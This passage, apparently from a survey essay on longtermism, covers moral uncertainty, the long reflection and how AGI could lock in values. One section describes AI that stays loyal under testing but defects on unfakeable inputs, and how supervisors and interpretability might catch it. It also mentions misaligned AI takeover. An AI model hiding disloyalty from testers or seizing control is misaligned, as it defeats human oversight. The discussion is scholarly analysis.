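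The 54 per cent chance of a catastrophe assumes that the errors are independent. Williams points out that some of the possible errors exclude each other, since a country can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all 15 errors excluded one another, the chance would rise to 75 per cent. But errors can also go together, for instance because they share a mistaken idea of who matters morally. If the 15 judgements were either all right or all wrong, the chance would be only 5 per cent.

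A society also cannot avoid moral mistakes by being cautious, since it may be fighting too many foreign wars or failing to rescue people from tyrants. Williams therefore recommends that society prepare generally by speeding up intellectual progress, especially in ethics, so that it finds its mistakes sooner, and by staying flexible enough to correct them. It might save money to compensate people it has wronged, and pass laws that expire unless the people who have lived under them vote to renew them. Williams thinks these preparations are worth sacrifices on the scale of a war.

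One of Williams's examples came close to being a lock-in. In 1861, hoping to prevent a civil war, the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and ruled out any later amendment on the subject. The states never ratified it. Williams argues that even defenders of slavery should have opposed the amendment, because they could have been wrong.

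Flexibility is less attractive to anyone who has already found the right answer. If laws are easy to repeal, good ones can be lost as well as bad ones, so a society might reasonably want to entrench a ban on slavery. Williams also concedes that extreme measures for the sake of progress, such as giving up some freedom or privacy, could be mistakes that later generations have to undo.

### The long reflection

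Ord and MacAskill made a more ambitious proposal, the long reflection, a period in which humanity would work out what is valuable before committing to any one future. *The Precipice*, as quoted in *What is existential security*, makes it the second of three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. It then reflects, and only afterwards tries to achieve its potential.

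EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists proposals for how long this would take, ranging from centuries to millions of years. In one interview, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years, with far more knowledge and technology than we have, before anyone set out to settle the stars. If civilisation could then last a billion years, the debate would take only 0.001 per cent of that time, so even a slight improvement in what humanity did afterwards would outweigh the delay.

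Evidence could come from migration as well as debate. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill suggested that many different cultures should exist side by side and that people should be fairly free to move between them, since where people choose to move gives some evidence about which societies are better to live in. He also wanted to stop any one culture from conquering the others, and to discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power. The long reflection is one possible form of viatopia, a society on course for a near-best future.

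### What could go wrong with a long pause

The calculation about 10,000 years assumes that people would use the time to learn. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, doubted that they would. People who misunderstand the world do badly in trade, war and engineering, so these activities encourage habits of careful thought that are also useful in ethics. A society that had suspended growth and conquest would lose much of this discipline. Ideas could then spread because they were enjoyable to believe, or because believers shunned anyone who disagreed. Larks's example is Japan, which secluded itself for two centuries without, as far as Larks knew, making any great advance as a result.

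Larks also worried about capture. Without growth, one group can gain only what another loses, so groups would use moral arguments to compete and would have a strong incentive to develop theories that showed they deserved more. Migration might not correct this, because a society that extorted resources from its neighbours could be a very pleasant place to move to. And if no country may become too powerful, the most attractive ones might have to close their borders, which would remove the evidence that migration was supposed to provide.

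Much of this criticism depends on reading the long reflection as hostile to growth. Larks admitted that MacAskill does not clearly prohibit growth, but thought future generations might well interpret the idea as prohibiting it. A reader of the essay added that many altruists form their values in response to urgent suffering, so people who grew up after society had dealt with every emergency might end up with different values. It is hard to say whether those would be better or worse.

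The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, feared that the pause would never end. He objected that small local choices constantly add up to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries, he argued, would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics. People would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, any small group could block the attempt, and Hanson saw a real possibility that "this regime could continue forever".

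That would be a mediocre lock-in created by people who were trying to avoid one. The more reflection improves the future, the less this danger counts against a pause. If the future is worth 0.3 without reflection, 0.6 after successful reflection and 0.05 if the reflection never ends, the pause is worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below about 55 per cent. If successful reflection raises the value only to 0.35, the limit falls to about 17 per cent.

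Commenters on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* disagreed about how bad an endless reflection would be. One preferred it to destruction by AI, or to the hypothetical society in Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where copied human minds compete for work. Hanson replied that he would prefer that society, even without constraints, to an eternal long reflection. Another commenter said artificial general intelligence would probably arrive within a century or two, so a debate lasting many centuries might end too late to matter.

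According to the EA Forum, critics have argued that almost eliminating existential risk would require large and irreversible decisions about global government, space and the enhancement of human minds. People were supposed to postpone those decisions until they had reflected. A society can leave some of them open for longer than others, but it can't avoid choosing before it knows what is valuable.

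### Combining rival views

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, set out a method for making such choices. They treat uncertainty about morality much like uncertainty about facts. A moral theory gives each option a degree of choiceworthiness, which measures how strong the reasons are for choosing it according to that theory. One multiplies this by one's confidence in the theory and adds up the results:

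EC(A) = p₁c₁(A) + p₂c₂(A) + … + pₙcₙ(A),

where pᵢ is the probability that theory i is correct and cᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A if it is. The best option has the highest total, which they call its expected choiceworthiness.

The method lets a less likely moral theory prevail when more is at stake under that theory. For example, someone who thinks animals probably don't matter morally may still have good reason to avoid meat, because eating it could be very wrong if they do.

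The difficulty is that two moral theories may not measure value in the same unit. Suppose you are 60 per cent confident in a theory on which A is better than B by 1, and 40 per cent confident in another on which B is better than A by 1. If you weight each theory by your confidence in it, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. But the second theory's numbers only compare differences in value within that theory, so doubling them all leaves the theory unchanged. B then wins by 0.8 to 0.6.

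The scale from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future also works only within a single moral view. Averaging its values across several views assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all of them.

### Three views of the same utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill use three versions of utilitarianism to illustrate the problem. In the first, there is no limit to how good or bad a future can be. In the second, both are limited, and in the third, only how good it can be is limited.

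| View | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −1 |
| Limits on good and bad | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Limit on good only | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 |

Someone who finds the three equally likely could average each column. Common-sense utopia would then be worth (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533. It would count as a mostly-great future, and making it permanent would lose less than half of the possible value.

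This average rests on an arbitrary choice to make the gap between extinction and the best feasible future the same size on every moral view. One could instead equalise the gap between the worst future and extinction, or between the worst future and the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill find all three methods implausible because they depend on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a view that sets no upper limit on value, this meant the best feasible future was vastly better than anyone had supposed. Fixing that future's value at 1 would shrink every other value on the view, so someone choosing between two familiar policies would have to give the view less than a billionth of its earlier weight. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it absurd to discount a moral view this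 much because of a discovery about the size of the universe.

MacAskill developed a statistical alternative with Cotton-Barratt and Ord. It uses a fixed probability distribution over outcomes and rescales every moral view so that its values have the same variance. No view then has higher stakes than the others in general, although one may have more at stake in a particular decision.

The last method puts all three views on one scale by comparing them in pairs. The view without limits and the view that limits only goodness treat suffering the same way, so it is natural to suppose that the worst future is equally bad on both. The two views that limit goodness treat happy futures the same way, so the best future is plausibly equally good on both.

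To give the worst futures in the table the same value on all three views, one has to multiply every number on the view without limits by 10,000. The best feasible future is then worth 10,000 on that view and 1 on the other two, while common-sense utopia is worth 1 on that view and 0.8 on the other two. The three views now give similar values to common-sense utopia but very different values to the best feasible future. On average, the best feasible future is worth 3,334 and common-sense utopia 0.87, so common-sense utopia achieves only about 0.026 per cent of the possible value.

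### A safe option and an ambitious one

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options. The safety-focused option has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of eutopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia.

The next table gives their values, calculated from the figures above, with eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst. Each row is scaled so that, on the combined view, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1.

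| Gap treated as equal on every view | Common-sense utopia | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst to extinction | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Worst to best | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

In the top row, the ambitious option is far worse than extinction, almost entirely because of the view that limits only goodness. On that view, a 10 per cent chance of dystopia lowers expected value by 1,000 times as much as the best future could add. The ambitious option would match the safe one only if its chance of dystopia fell to about 1 in 20,000. In the bottom row, the ambitious option is about ten times as good as the safe one, mainly because the view without limits now has most of the weight.

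With variance normalisation, Moorhouse and MacAskill find the two options almost equally attractive, with the safe one slightly ahead. That result depends on the starting probabilities. The less likely people think dystopia is in general, the more heavily this method counts any particular risk of it. On the view that limits how good a future can be but not how bad, if the worst future has a starting probability of one in four, a 10 per cent risk of it lowers an option's value by about 0.23 standard deviations. If the starting probability is 1 in 10,000, the same risk lowers the value by about 10 standard deviations.

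Whether a permanent common-sense utopia is a failure therefore depends partly on which method is used, and philosophers have not settled that question. If confidence in the three views is held fixed, the same society is mostly great under the first method, moderately disappointing under the next two, and nearly worthless under the last. Further argument about happiness or population would remove the disagreement only if it changed how likely the views are.

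Moorhouse and MacAskill consider variance and pairwise comparisons the more plausible methods. Both methods make the gap between extinction and the best feasible future larger on the unlimited view than on either of the others. They tentatively conclude that the unlimited view should have the most influence when every option is better than extinction, which makes mostly-great futures rarer. One objection they mention is that, before knowing what the universe was like, defenders of the unlimited view would have wanted the most influence in universes where people could create far more value than in ours. If defenders of different views could have traded influence in this way, those of the unlimited view would have given up most of their influence in our universe.

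### When one view takes over

A method that gives more weight to views with higher stakes can let a very unlikely view determine the whole choice. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident in the view that both good and bad have limits, and 1 per cent in the view that neither does. On the pairwise scale, the safe option is worth 5.8 and the ambitious one 60.6. This person is almost certain that common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 of the best feasible future, but would have to act as though it were worth less than 0.01.

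The problem gets worse if there are more extreme views to consider. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses the idea that the best use of matter and energy is enormously better than ordinary good uses. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it is ten times better, a 9 per cent chance that it is a thousand times better, and a 0.9 per cent chance that it is a hundred thousand times better. These possibilities contribute 9, 90 and 900 to the expected value of the best use, so the least likely contributes the most. Each further possibility could be a hundred times more extreme than the last, and it seems unreasonable to call each one a hundred times less likely. If the possibilities never end, the sum grows without limit and the expected value is not finite.

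Fixing the best feasible future at 1 on every view prevents this particular explosion, but it can also lead to fanaticism, as the figure of −333 shows. Capping how much any view can count would help with both problems, though someone would have to justify the cap.

### If nobody can compare the views

*Beyond Existential Risk* notes that there is no consensus on how to compare stakes across moral theories, or even on whether such comparisons mean anything. A utilitarian measures how much well-being an act produces, while a Kantian asks whether it treats people merely as means, and neither theory seems to provide a way to convert one standard into the other. If no conversion exists, one can't hedge between the theories by adding up their stakes.

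In *Intertheoretic value comparison*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney offered a limited reply. He accepted that the general schemes for comparing theories seem to have fatal flaws, but argued that some groups of theories share enough principles to be compared. The three utilitarian views are promising because the pairwise method relies on what they have in common. A view on which people have a duty to leave other planets untouched would be much harder to add.

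Even where moral theories can be compared, simple lessons are hard to draw. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty*, argued that writers had moved too quickly from moral uncertainty to practical conclusions, given that there are many reasonable ways to compare theories and that moral issues interact. For instance, whether it is good to create billions of digital minds depends both on whether they can be harmed or benefited and on whether extra happy lives make the world better, so considering only one of these questions could easily lead to the wrong answer.

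Someone who rejects all comparisons still has to choose, and could treat the theories as voters, an analogy that MacAskill and colleagues explore for theories that only rank options. The safe option would win here by two votes to one, since only the view without limits favours the ambitious one. But a vote ignores how much better one option is than the other. On the view that limits both good and bad, the safe option is only slightly better, at 0.77 against 0.6, whereas on the view without limits it is worth 0.05 against 0.6 for the ambitious option.

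For the sceptic, a permanent common-sense utopia can't be given a single overall value as a fraction of the best future, because it is nearly worthless on one view and mostly great on two others. Some of the choices that lead to it are easier to judge, because one option is better on every view. If digital minds can suffer, a common-sense utopia that treats them kindly is better on all three versions of utilitarianism than an otherwise identical one that neglects them. People could therefore call the permanent neglect a loss without agreeing on how to compare the views.

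## How values and institutions could become permanent, 2022 to 2025

Increasing returns alone cannot make a society permanently mediocre, because new inventions and organised reforms can still change it. Between 2022 and 2025, several writers argued that advanced AI could prevent such changes, perhaps within the century. Critics doubted that anything people do now, other than causing or preventing extinction, will have permanent effects.

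### Values that lasted and values that rulers destroyed

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* compares history to molten glass, which can take many shapes while hot but is hard to change once it sets. The book calls this hardening "value lock-in", and a world government or a dominant artificial general intelligence (AGI) might cause it, according to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*.

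Ancient China is a partial example. Happier World's *What is value lock-in*, a video based on the book, retells the story. During a long period of wars, many philosophies competed in what historians call the Hundred Schools of Thought. One was Confucianism, which taught respect for parents and obedience to authority. The Qin dynasty then conquered its rivals and fell 15 years later. *Annals of Counterfactual Han* recounts that its successors, the Han, governed for 400 years under a Confucian ideology that likened the state to a father and its citizens to his children.

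The book's main example of a change that might never have happened is the campaign against slavery that began in the late eighteenth century. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) reports that MacAskill considers it one of the most important changes of values in history. If its success depended on chance, a rich industrial world could have kept slavery.

Rulers have also tried to settle such questions by force. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I burned Protestants and made everyone attend Catholic Mass. A few years later her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. MacAskill repeats these cases in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* as evidence that people with power often try to entrench their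 values. The English case also shows that a ruler's death could easily undo the attempt.

Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, identified three contentious claims behind the glass metaphor: that society is fairly malleable now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from plasticity to rigidity. The historical cases give the last claim little support. Confucian government was very durable, but China has since had several revolutions, and even two thousand years is short by the standards of this debate, so anyone who expects permanence has to explain why the future will differ from the past.

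*AGI and Lock-in* examines what brought earlier regimes down. Foreign powers were often responsible. They defeated Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and Japan, which had almost given up guns, took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Sometimes the cause was a new technology, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Regimes have also changed after soldiers or citizens rebelled, or after leaders died. The economist Bryan Caplan thought succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. However, an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Longer lives would therefore do little to preserve a regime still exposed to invasion and revolt.

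### Storing a set of values

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that people have built AGI, by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They ask what a determined and well-funded group could then do to make an institution last, but say little about whether anyone would want to.

The institution needs a record of its purpose. Written records are poor at this, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of technologies they never imagined. A stored mind, which could answer new questions, might be an emulation of a human brain or, more probably, an AI system that had spent a long time discussing with the founders how their principles apply to unusual cases. The founders' aim could be as narrow as reverence for one religion or as open as making all future decisions democratically.

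Copying protects such a record from decay. Suppose that each copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted in a year, and that a machine resets all the copies to the majority value every year. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong in a given year is about 1 in 3,400. With eleven, it is about 1 in 2.3 billion. Each additional copy takes the same amount of storage but divides the risk by a roughly constant factor, so a modest amount of storage can make the record extremely reliable. Modern error-correcting codes need far less extra storage than this.

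The calculation assumes that errors occur independently. A meteor that hit the building would destroy every copy in it, so the institution would also keep copies in many places and replace any that were lost. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could erase the record.

### Interpreting and enforcing them

The machines in charge might not follow the founders' values even if those values are perfectly recorded. An AI system that governs has to learn about a changing world, and what it learns could alter its goals, especially if they are as mixed up with its other beliefs as human values seem to be.

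Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that when a difficult case comes up, the institution start a fresh copy of the stored mind, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask it for a ruling. Because the order in which a copy hears the arguments might affect its answer, the institution briefs several copies in different ways and has them discuss the case. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

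Other AI systems would do the everyday work of governing, and the institution could often reset them to a state it had already tested. Some jobs need more accumulated experience than frequent resets allow. If an AI system had researched a problem for years, copies of it that had spent much less time on the problem would supervise it, and each new design would need their approval. Testers could also put systems through simulated crises and inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

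These checks might miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it sees something no tester could have faked, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise. The authors propose supervising a system closely whenever it meets such an input, and relying on tools that reveal what it is computing. They think these tools are more likely than not to become good enough, but they cannot rule out every source of drift.

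Good arguments create a different problem, because learning from them can look like value drift. Suppose copies of the stored mind hear a new philosophical argument and decide the founders were wrong, while copies that have not heard it insist the founders were right. The first group may have learned something, or its values may have drifted. An institution that feared drift most could choose a tolerable option and keep its systems from ever encountering the argument again. It could also stop all philosophy, or even all technological progress.

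This matters for mediocre futures because the surest way to keep a set of values forever is to stop asking whether they are mistaken. The authors are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth because it could do so while stagnating completely. They accept that institutions that kept investigating might all reach similar conclusions, for example if there are moral truths to discover. In that case, only institutions that refused to investigate some questions could preserve whatever values they began with.

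### The assumption that AI can be aligned

The scheme assumes that people can align AI, meaning build systems that reliably pursue the goals they were built for. When Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman wrote, nobody knew how to do this for advanced systems. They argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. It would need systems of only roughly human ability. It could ban rival AI, which would let it use slow and expensive methods that would lose in a competitive market. Its founders might also accept AI whose values nearly matched their own, if the alternative was to trust many generations of human successors.

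The authors expect that if alignment fails, misaligned AI will end up in charge, so failure would not return the world to ordinary politics. They also point out that resetting, copying and interrogating minds would be a grave wrong if those minds had moral standing. An institution that preserved a pleasant human society by these means might then be much worse than mediocre.

### Disasters, rebels and aliens

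An institution with unchallenged military and economic power would still face natural disasters. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate by Ord that these have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century. At that rate, the chance of at least one in a million years would be 63 per cent. But large asteroids and volcanic eruptions endanger the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills crops. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared. They could also leave for other star systems long before the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable.

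Loyal AI systems could do every job the institution depended on, so strikes and mutinies would no longer threaten it. It could even assign a separate AI system to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with about the computing power of a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour to rent, and the authors expected the price to fall and the world to become much richer. They doubted that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, organizing a rival power, or escaping into space to start one. Citizens could still say almost anything, because no opinion could bring down the government.

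Aliens are the main exception, since they might be stronger than the institution when they met it. According to the models the paper cites, that meeting is probably billions of years away. The paper concludes that, aliens aside, it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

Hanson was less impressed when *What We Owe the Future* came out. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that immortality doesn't produce stable values or world domination. Cities, firms and nations can live indefinitely, but their values often change. Software can also last indefinitely, but it "consistently rots". Bacteria, which biologists long considered immortal, compete fiercely without any of them taking over.

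The scheme of fresh copies and supervisors addresses part of Hanson's objection. Software rots largely because people keep changing it and everything around it, while a stored copy of the original does not change. But Hanson is right that someone has to gain dominance first, and *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that someone will instead of arguing for it. Hanson also extended his worry about the long reflection to any central power strong enough to limit competition between cultures.

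### Permanence without an enforced constitution

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* adds routes to lock-in that do not require a world government. For example, two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI to obey it, as long as each could verify what the other had built. Neither would have to trust the other's future leaders.

Very long lives could also make values and institutions permanent. Old rulers and voters have always died and made way for people with different views. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. Sandberg's figure of four extra years would not apply to such a regime, because the copies would have replaced the colleagues and officers who usually overthrow dictators.

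People might also design their successors. Most new minds will probably be artificial, and their makers will choose what those minds prefer. Parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects were certain to approve of the regime would not need secret police. A free society could also make its values permanent if its members made sure that the next generation shared their moral views. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances when an older generation dies and a new one grows up with better ideas. If moral progress works the same way, well-meaning parents could end it by designing children who share their views.

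Adults could alter themselves too. A believer might choose to become incapable of doubting a religion, or a party member might make their loyalty permanent to prove their commitment. Some preferences would be self-reinforcing, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher and to keep that wish. MacAskill suspects that people other than fanatics would also alter themselves, because communities might press their members to become unable to accept views that most people found repellent.

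Several causes of upheaval could disappear at the same time. A civilisation that had made every major invention would face no further shocks from new technology, and better forecasting would help its leaders avoid the blunders that have ruined other regimes. Concentrated power would remove outside competition. MacAskill notes that a world dictator might still reflect or step down, so the future would not be completely settled. But a dictator would never have to listen to an opposing argument, and people who seize such power are more likely than most to be cruel.

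The distribution of power could also become permanent while many groups share it. A technology is defence-dominant if holding a position is much easier than conquering it. In the past, defenders never kept this advantage, because attackers eventually found ways past castles and trenches. But after the last important invention, the balance would stop shifting. If defenders had the advantage then, each owner of a star system could keep it indefinitely, and the first distribution of stars would shape every later one, even if owners traded or gave some away. On a view that values resources in proportion to how well people use them, a future in which ten groups held equal shares and only one used its share well would be stuck at about a tenth of its potential.

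This distribution might happen early. The Sun releases enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base, along with radio telescopes to receive further instructions.

### How ten years of power could become permanent

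Nobody would need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders are very likely to hold power for ten years. They use those years to make another 20 very likely, then use the 20 to prepare for 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The arithmetic depends on how the risk of losing power changes. Suppose the leaders have a 5 per cent chance of losing power in each term.

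| Length of terms | Chance of losing power in each term | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ten years | 5% | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
| Doubling each time | 5% | 70% | 42% |
| Doubling each time | 5%, then halving each time | 90% | 90% |

In the top row, the leaders repeat what they did before, as most past rulers have had to, while in the other rows they gain better tools each term. The result depends on whether a regime can make its power more secure at this pace, and no regime has yet shown that it can.

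Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a similar process and explain why it would be easier to begin than a sudden lock-in. The leaders could spread the effort over time and wait for better technology. They would not have to know at the start what they wanted to preserve. A group unwilling to fix its values could first make society stable in other ways, then grow more certain of its values over the centuries, without anyone ever deciding to lock them in.

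A good society could begin locking in its values for good reasons, which makes the process worrying for anyone concerned about mediocre futures. MacAskill gives the example of a world that commits only to a few minimal moral norms, which then lead step by step to a much more thorough lock-in. He also thinks the process may already have begun. If the United States built superintelligent AI first and AI systems then enforced institutions based on liberal ideas, the people who wrote its constitution would have shaped the very distant future in a way they would have welcomed.

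### What people would have to want

Every mechanism needs both a technology and someone willing to use it in a particular way.

| Mechanism | What has to be technically possible | What people would have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution enforced by AI | Aligning AI with a detailed goal and correcting drift | To bind their successors and arm the machines |
| Very long lives | Stopping ageing or copying minds | To keep power instead of passing it on |
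| Designed successors | Setting a new mind's preferences reliably | To make the next generation agree with them |
| Self-modification | Changing one's own beliefs precisely | To put some of them beyond doubt |
| Technological maturity | Running out of major inventions | To carry on inventing until then |
| Concentrated power | A decisive military and economic lead | To use the lead and refuse to share it |
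| Ownership of stars | Defence that is far cheaper than attack | To claim stars early and keep them |

*AGI and Lock-in* deals mainly with the middle column. It acknowledges that few people might build an institution that they themselves could not later change. *Persistent Path-Dependence* makes predictions about the right-hand column as well. Those predictions are harder to test because nobody has ever had these choices.

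People might choose stability for several reasons. Libertarians might want permanent protection for individual freedom, and nearly everyone might want a permanent ban on weapons that could end civilisation. Staying in power usually helps people achieve whatever they value, and someone who fears that fascists will one day take over may think it reckless not to prevent this permanently. A very wealthy society could also pay for stability and still let everyone live in luxury.

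Fear could have the same effect. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if machines thought much faster than people, a single year could bring as many wars and changes of power as decades do now. Leaders might need far more stable institutions just to survive their own natural lifespans, and could then make those institutions last longer with little extra effort. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the pressure by imagining the past century's events happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that he and his colleagues would have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

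Society also becomes more likely to have entered a permanent state as time passes. If it has a 1 per cent chance each century of entering a state that it never leaves, the chance that it does so within 50,000 years is more than 99 per cent. This argument does not show which state that will be, or that society will enter it soon.

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. For example, suppose an observer today gives even odds that the future will be worth 1 or 0. If the variance fell by a third by 2100, the observer would then put the odds of the good outcome at either 79 per cent or 21 per cent, a large shift that would still leave the outcome uncertain.

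The estimate is a personal judgement. MacAskill cites forecasts from Metaculus, a prediction website, that gave AGI a 77 per cent chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90 per cent chance by 2100, but those forecasts cover only when AGI will exist. He expects people to use it in this way mostly because they have always tried to hold on to power, and because a small lead in AI could quickly become a decisive one.

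### The objection that effects wash out

Most things that people do make less and less difference over time. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, modelled this as a yearly probability r that some event cancels the effect of an action. An asteroid might destroy the civilisation that someone had saved, or a later reformer might have passed the same law anyway. If an effect is worth b in each year that it lasts, its expected total value is

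∫₀^∞ b·e^(−rt) dt = b/r.

A reform with a 1 per cent chance of being cancelled each year delivers 100 years of benefits on average, and one with a one-in-a-million chance delivers a million years.

Tarsney used the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. He assumed that spending it on public health in poor countries would produce 10,000 years of healthy life. For spending it on reducing existential risk, he made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that it would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by only 2 in 100 trillion. If people eventually settle the stars, reducing risk does more good as long as r is below about 0.000135, or one cancelling event every 7,400 years on average. If they stay on Earth, r has to be below 0.000000012, or one every 83 million years. These limits depend heavily on his pessimistic assumptions. If $1 million reduced the risk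 by one in ten billion, and life in the solar system became a hundred times as valuable as it is now, the limit for an Earth-bound civilisation would rise to about 0.006.

Tarsney suspected that r, the rate at which later events cancel an intervention's effect, is much higher for changes in values and institutions than for preventing extinction, because later generations can reverse a reform, or make it themselves if today's reformers fail. A reform makes a lasting difference only if it would endure once made and its absence would endure otherwise. Protecting good laws achieves little in the very long run if a society without them would soon have adopted them.

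The mechanisms of permanence could sharply lower r, the yearly cancellation rate, for some institutions, and even a small chance of this changes a reform's expected value. Suppose a reform has a 99 per cent chance of facing a yearly cancellation rate of 1 per cent, and a 1 per cent chance of becoming part of an AI-enforced constitution with a rate of one in a million. Its expected value is then 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about 10,100 years of its benefits, nearly all of which comes from the unlikely case. As Tarsney noted about his own results, this kind of reasoning is open to the charge of fanaticism.

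During *Existential Choices Debate Week*, an online event in March 2025, one participant argued to MacAskill that extinction is permanent, while efforts to improve values seem much more likely to lose their effect unless a lock-in happens soon. The case for improving the future therefore appeared to depend on expecting a lock-in. MacAskill largely agreed. He thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, either through AGI-enforced institutions or through the defence of star systems. In his view, a reform made now would matter mainly by influencing the direction of a later lock-in. A law on the rights of digital minds, for example, might disappear within decades but still influence what a permanent constitution said about them. The participant's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely as lock-in, though that depended on what "lock-in" meant.

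### Is extinction really a special case?

Preventing extinction also has lasting value only if civilisation then survives for a long time. David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, used a simple model to show how demanding this is. If every century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent per century, the future is worth four centuries; if it is 0.1 per cent, the future is worth 999. A permanent 1 per cent improvement in the quality of life is therefore worth 4 per cent of a century at the higher risk and about ten centuries at the lower. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century in either case.

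Reducing extinction risk is far more valuable if humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by lasting safety. If the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the value falls back to a tenth of a century, because humanity will probably not survive to reach safety. Thorstad doubted that growing wisdom or wealth would end the danger so soon and so completely. He asked whether anyone really imagines that institutions founded today to reduce risk will still exist, or have successors, millions of years from now.

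Thorstad set aside one possible answer, that AI might end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every risk. Such an entity would be much like the institution in *AGI and Lock-in*. Anyone who relies on it to make survival permanent accepts that machines could make other features of society permanent.

MacAskill also questions whether human extinction would permanently end civilisation. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would develop intelligence and rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth remains habitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at about 50 per cent. If both chances are one half, the probability that the region stays empty is one quarter. Preventing extinction would then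 be worth about 75 per cent less than if extinction always left the region empty, provided the replacements were as good as humanity. Anyone who expects them to be worse is comparing the quality of civilisations over the very long run.

Both probabilities are guesses. Tarsney cites research in which plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude. The chance that aliens would take humanity's place could therefore be close to 0 or close to 1.

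MacAskill's point about AI takeover does not depend on such an estimate. AI systems that displaced humanity would probably build their own civilisation, so the universe would not be empty. People who want to prevent a takeover for the sake of the distant future must therefore believe that an AI civilisation would be lastingly worse than a human one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to make that judgement while refusing to make any about, say, whether the United States or China dominates the world after superintelligence. A critic could answer that human societies resemble one another far more than they resemble an AI civilisation. But that answer depends on how much human-run futures differ in value, and MacAskill and Moorhouse have argued that they differ enormously.

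## Whether reflection and trade would correct a mediocre future, 2025

People can sometimes reach a narrow target by aiming for it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, examines whether people might similarly reach a great future by working out what is valuable and aiming for it. If people usually did this, a mediocre society would tend to improve before anything made it permanent.

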